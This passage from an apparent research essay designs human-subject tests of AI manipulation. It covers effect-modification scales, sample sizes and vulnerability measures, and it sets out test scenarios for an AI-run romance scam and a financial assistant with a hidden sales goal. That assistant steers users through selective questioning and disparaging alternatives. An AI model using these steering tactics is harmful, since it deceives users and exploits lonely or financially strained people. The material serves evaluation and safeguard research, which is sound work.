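| Lonely people | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.7 |
| Everyone else | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.4 |

Loneliness is a risk factor here because lonely people comply more often with both models. Manipulation adds 100 victims per 1,000 people among lonely people and others alike, so loneliness isn't an effect modifier when the effect is measured in percentage points. The odds ratio is smaller for lonely people, however, so by that measure loneliness is an effect modifier, and manipulation seems to affect lonely people less.

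Both calculations are correct. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that effect modification depends on whether researchers compare differences or ratios. If loneliness and manipulation both affect compliance, the effect of manipulation must vary with loneliness on at least one of these two scales. A claim that loneliness does or doesn't modify the effect therefore means little unless the researchers name the scale.

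Two groups can also have the same odds ratio but very different numbers of extra victims. If manipulation doubled the odds of compliance for both lonely people and everyone else, the rate would rise from 20% to 33% in the first group and from 5% to just under 10% in the second. That would be about 133 extra victims per 1,000 lonely people and 45 per 1,000 others.

Researchers should report both scales, along with the percentages behind them. If a summary has room for only one, percentage points are the better choice because they show how many more people comply. Akbulut and colleagues present their main results as odds ratios but also publish the underlying counts, so readers can calculate the differences. Readers shouldn't estimate differences from the odds ratios alone. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* (Kalilani and Atashili, 2006) shows that using odds ratios in place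 of risk ratios can give the wrong answer, and that the size of the error depends partly on how common the outcome is.

According to Dahabreh and colleagues, researchers need to adjust only for effect modifiers if they want to apply just the difference between conditions to another population. To apply the compliance rates themselves, they must also adjust for risk factors linked to taking part in the study. Most scam research has no control group, so it can identify possible risk factors but not effect modifiers. A manipulation test should therefore record the best-supported risk factors and check whether they modify the model's effect.

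That check needs a large sample. Salvi and colleagues, who tested whether a chatbot could steer people towards sponsored books, calculated that they needed 400 people per condition to detect an effect of about 10 points, or 800 to compare two conditions. *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) gives a formula for how many more it takes to detect an equally large difference between two groups' effects:

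sample needed = *n* ÷ (*r* × (1 − *r*)),

where *n* is the sample that can detect the overall effect and *r* is the share of participants in one of the groups. If half the participants are lonely, the 800 become 3,200. If only 5% are lonely, they become almost 17,000. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many again. With equal groups, this accounts for Gelman's 16-fold estimate, the subject of the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

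Few developers will run a test with 12,800 people. A smaller test can still show that high-risk people comply more often, and roughly how much more often. But it can't rule out that the model affects them more than it affects other people, and developers should state this limit in their report.

### Five core measures

Every test on people could include the same five measures, which would let researchers compare results and reweight them later. All five could fit in a survey of a few minutes.

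| Measure | A short way to ask | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scam knowledge | Which of these scams have you heard of? (The list includes the one in the test and an invented one.) | Asking just before the test gives it away |
| Cognition | A brief memory test, such as repeating numbers backwards | Online participants can write the numbers down |
| Financial strain | Could you find $2,000 next month if you needed it? | The sum needs adjusting for other countries |
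| Loneliness | How often do you feel left out, lack companionship or feel isolated? | People may hide it |
| Someone to consult | Is there anyone you could ask about an offer, and would you ask them? | Advice doesn't always protect people |

The choice of these five factors depends on more than how well scam research supports them. Low financial literacy is better supported than loneliness, but it matters mainly when the decision is about money, so it belongs in only some tests. Emotional arousal changes within minutes, so researchers have to measure or create it during the test.

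The test should ask separately about knowledge of a specific scam, because this knowledge reduced vulnerability by up to 86% in the Better Business Bureau survey by DeLiema and colleagues. The invented scam on the list helps identify people who claim to have heard of every scam.

The questions on money and loneliness come from the survey of known mail scam victims, where the three loneliness questions had an alpha of 0.81. Alpha measures how consistently people answer the questions in a scale, and its maximum is 1. The survey's four-question scale of risky habits was also short but much less consistent, with an alpha of 0.39, mainly because hanging up on telemarketers had little connection with the other habits.

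The question about advice has two parts because, in the Better Business Bureau survey, having nobody to ask and choosing not to ask were associated with losses to different types of scam. The survey of known victims asked only how often people sought financial advice. When DeLiema and colleagues left out respondents with missing answers, those who sought advice more often reported significantly *more* fraud.

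Researchers could use an existing scam scale instead, but each has drawbacks:

- **Susceptibility to Scams scale.** This has five statements on subjects such as telemarketers and offers that seem too good to be true. According to *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults*, people with poorer cognition, literacy and well-being tend to score as more susceptible. But part of it is about phone calls from strangers, which have little to do with using an assistant. Studies also score it differently. That paper averages answers from 1 to 7, while *Practical judgment in aging* adds them up to a maximum of 35.
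- **Japanese scam vulnerability scale.** A team that included dementia specialists and a consumer counsellor developed its nine questions, as *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* describes. People with cognitive decline can answer it, but *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* reports that its alpha is low.
- **Susceptibility-to-persuasion scale.** *We will make you like our research* presents a full version with 54 questions and a brief one with 30. Scores were related to three stages of complying with a scam, which suits a test that measures several steps, but even the brief version is too long for a core survey.

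For people whose memory is failing, researchers could also question someone who knows them. *Practical judgment in aging* used the Social Vulnerability Scale, in which a relative or friend rates how often the person has experienced fraud, exploitation and deception.

Participants should answer the core questions in a separate survey at least a week before the test, so that the questions don't put them on guard and the model can't influence the answers.

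The evidence for including general trust in AI is weak. It didn't predict who gave in to the models that Fan and colleagues tested, and neither did self-rated knowledge of AI. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, found that confidence mattered more. People were more likely to accept an AI's counterarguments when they were unsure of their judgement or found the question difficult. A single question about how confident someone feels about the decision may therefore be more useful than a long questionnaire about AI.

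### Why age is a poor stand-in

Recruiting people over 70 is easier than measuring cognition or loneliness, but most older people are not high-risk. Suppose 10% of people over 70 and 4% of younger people are high-risk, with the compliance rates of 20% and 2% from the earlier example. Average compliance would then be 3.8% among older people and 2.7% among younger people, a difference of about one point. Comparing age groups would therefore hide the 18-point difference between high-risk people and everyone else. A sample of 400 people over 70 would include only 40 who were high-risk.

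The direction of the age difference also depends on the scam, as the American figures for tech support and online shopping showed. Tests should still record age, because it is useful for reweighting and European law lists it as a vulnerability. They also need some very old participants, or their results can't apply to people of that age.

### An AI-run romance scam

In this threat, a criminal uses a model to befriend strangers over several weeks and persuade them to put money into a fake investment. The closest match is a romance scam, which the Better Business Bureau survey classes as an opportunity scam. Based on that survey, the test should include loneliness and earlier victimisation as factors in whether people reply, and financial fragility and keeping the offer secret as factors in whether they pay. These factors are only a rough guide, because opportunity scams also include fake jobs,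 lotteries and other offers.

About half the participants should be lonely, so that researchers can compare them with the rest. Each half should include enough people who are short of money, have nobody to consult or have never heard of the scam. Researchers are more likely to find these people through community organisations and long-running health studies than through student mailing lists.

The week of texting that Gressel and colleagues organised is a good starting point, but the volunteers had agreed to chat every day, so it couldn't measure how many people would drop out during the first few messages. A new test could send an unexpected message to people who had agreed months earlier to take part in occasional unannounced studies. Everyone would receive the same payment whether or not they replied, so those who kept chatting would do so by choice.

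The control group would chat with an AI that was just as friendly and available but didn't follow a scammer's plan for building trust. Both AIs would then make the same requests, and the researchers would record five outcomes:

1. whether the person replies
2. whether they are still chatting after a week
3. whether they move to another app when asked
4. whether they install a harmless program
5. whether they give up part of a bonus because their partner asks

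Giving up the bonus is the closest of these to a real loss, though the researchers would return it at the end. A participant who moves to another app but keeps the bonus has shown trust without giving up any money, and a single compliance score would not show this difference.

Staff would have to read the conversations to protect participants, because automatic filters are unreliable for this kind of scam. Gressel and colleagues tried three commercial filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. None flagged more than 19% of them, and every flag was a false alarm, such as a friendly joke flagged as harassment. Researchers running the test would probably also have to exclude people in severe distress, in which case the results wouldn't apply to that group.

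Reweighting is the hardest part because good data on the targets of romance scams are scarce. In the survey of known mail scam victims, 102 of 823 people reported paying someone who had posed as a relative, friend or romantic partner. Their records could provide a first set of weights, but the group is small, mixes different scams and includes nobody under 60. So researchers should report results for several possible mixtures of targets, including one made up almost entirely of lonely people.

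### A financial assistant with a hidden sales goal

In this example, a company tells its assistant to promote an investment fund without telling users that the company earns more from it. The most similar scam is an investment scam, although this fund is real and the user starts the conversation. The test should include people with low financial literacy, little emergency savings or a high tolerance for financial risk. Crowd-workers suit this test better than one based on romance scams, because the assistant's users are also online.

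In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, either fund could be a sensible choice. A clearer test would offer two funds that hold the same shares but charge different fees, so one is plainly worse. The sponsored fund should be the cheaper one for some participants. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulation of shopping assistants, also includes cases where the sponsored product is the best option. Without such cases, an evaluator can't tell whether an assistant is giving good advice or just promoting whatever is sponsored.

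The control group should talk to the same assistant without the sales goal, as in PUPPET. PUPPET measured only people's beliefs. Shen and colleagues recommend that future studies also measure what people do.

A manipulation test should first measure what the assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes how a platform can have its assistant ask about a feature on which the sponsored product does well. The customer answers truthfully, and the recommendation follows from the answers, but the assistant never asks about something the customer cares about more. For example, an investment assistant could ask at length about growth and never mention fees. In the paper's simulation, a mild commercial instruction had no effect, but an explicit instruction to steer customers using only questions did.

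Researchers should also record how the assistant describes the alternatives, because a test that counts only pushy language could miss much of the sales technique. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added warnings about the other books or barely described them. Enthusiastic praise for sponsored books was not significantly linked to people's choices, perhaps because the models praised nearly all of them.

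The main outcome is whether people put a real bonus into the more expensive fund. A pilot study is needed to set the size of the bonus. Salvi and colleagues let people swap their chosen book for cash. When they offered $2 in a pilot, nearly everyone took the cash. With $1, about 35% kept the book, which left room to detect a difference between conditions.

After making their choice, participants should learn about the sales goal and have a chance to change their minds. When Salvi and colleagues did this, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade them. The drop might be larger for a fund with higher fees, because people would have a clearer reason to regret their choice.

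Reweighting is easier here than for a romance scam. The company could ask a random sample of its users the five core questions, then weight the results towards those who ask about money. Outside researchers would need the company's cooperation or their own survey of people who use such assistants.

### Objections

The **cost** of finding high-risk people who are online is small for a company that trains language models. Salvi and colleagues paid people $0.14 each for a 45-second screening survey, so screening the 3,726 they turned away for rarely reading e-books cost about $520. If 5% of a population is at high risk, finding 384 such people would mean screening nearly 7,700. At the same rate of pay, a four-minute survey of that many people would cost about $5,700, plus the recruitment website's fees.

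Reaching people who are offline or have dementia costs much more, because it takes phone calls, home visits and trained staff. Developers could share one such group of participants and save it for models that differ substantially from earlier ones. Simulated users could help choose which approaches to test, but they can't yet replace these participants.

**Too many subgroup comparisons** would make false alarms likely. Five factors and four outcomes make 20 comparisons. If none of the factors mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. Choosing one main outcome in advance and testing each of the five factors at a 1% threshold lowers that chance to about 5%. The stricter threshold makes real differences harder to detect, which is another reason to keep the core short. Researchers can still explore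 other comparisons if they label them as exploratory. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a widely used guideline, says readers need to know which subgroup analyses researchers planned and which they thought of later.

**Stigma** is harder to avoid. Participants may be hurt to learn that researchers chose them because they were lonely, and a headline about "vulnerable users" could suggest that such people can't look after themselves. Reports should also say how many high-risk people refuse, which is 80% even in the invented example, and describe circumstances that can change rather than types of people. Companies also need to keep participants' answers away from their sales and advertising teams, who could use them to find the people the test is meant to protect.

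A published list of factors that may make people vulnerable to scams, such as loneliness or a lack of savings, would give offenders little help in choosing targets, because scam workers already select theirs.

A better test could produce more dangerous results, because they might show which message works best on which kind of person. An inexperienced criminal with a capable model could use that information immediately. Researchers should publish the core questions, each group's compliance rate and the method for calculating it, but share the most effective prompts and conversations only with people who need them to build or check safeguards. Restricting access makes the results harder to reproduce, but another team could still repeat the test with its own prompts.
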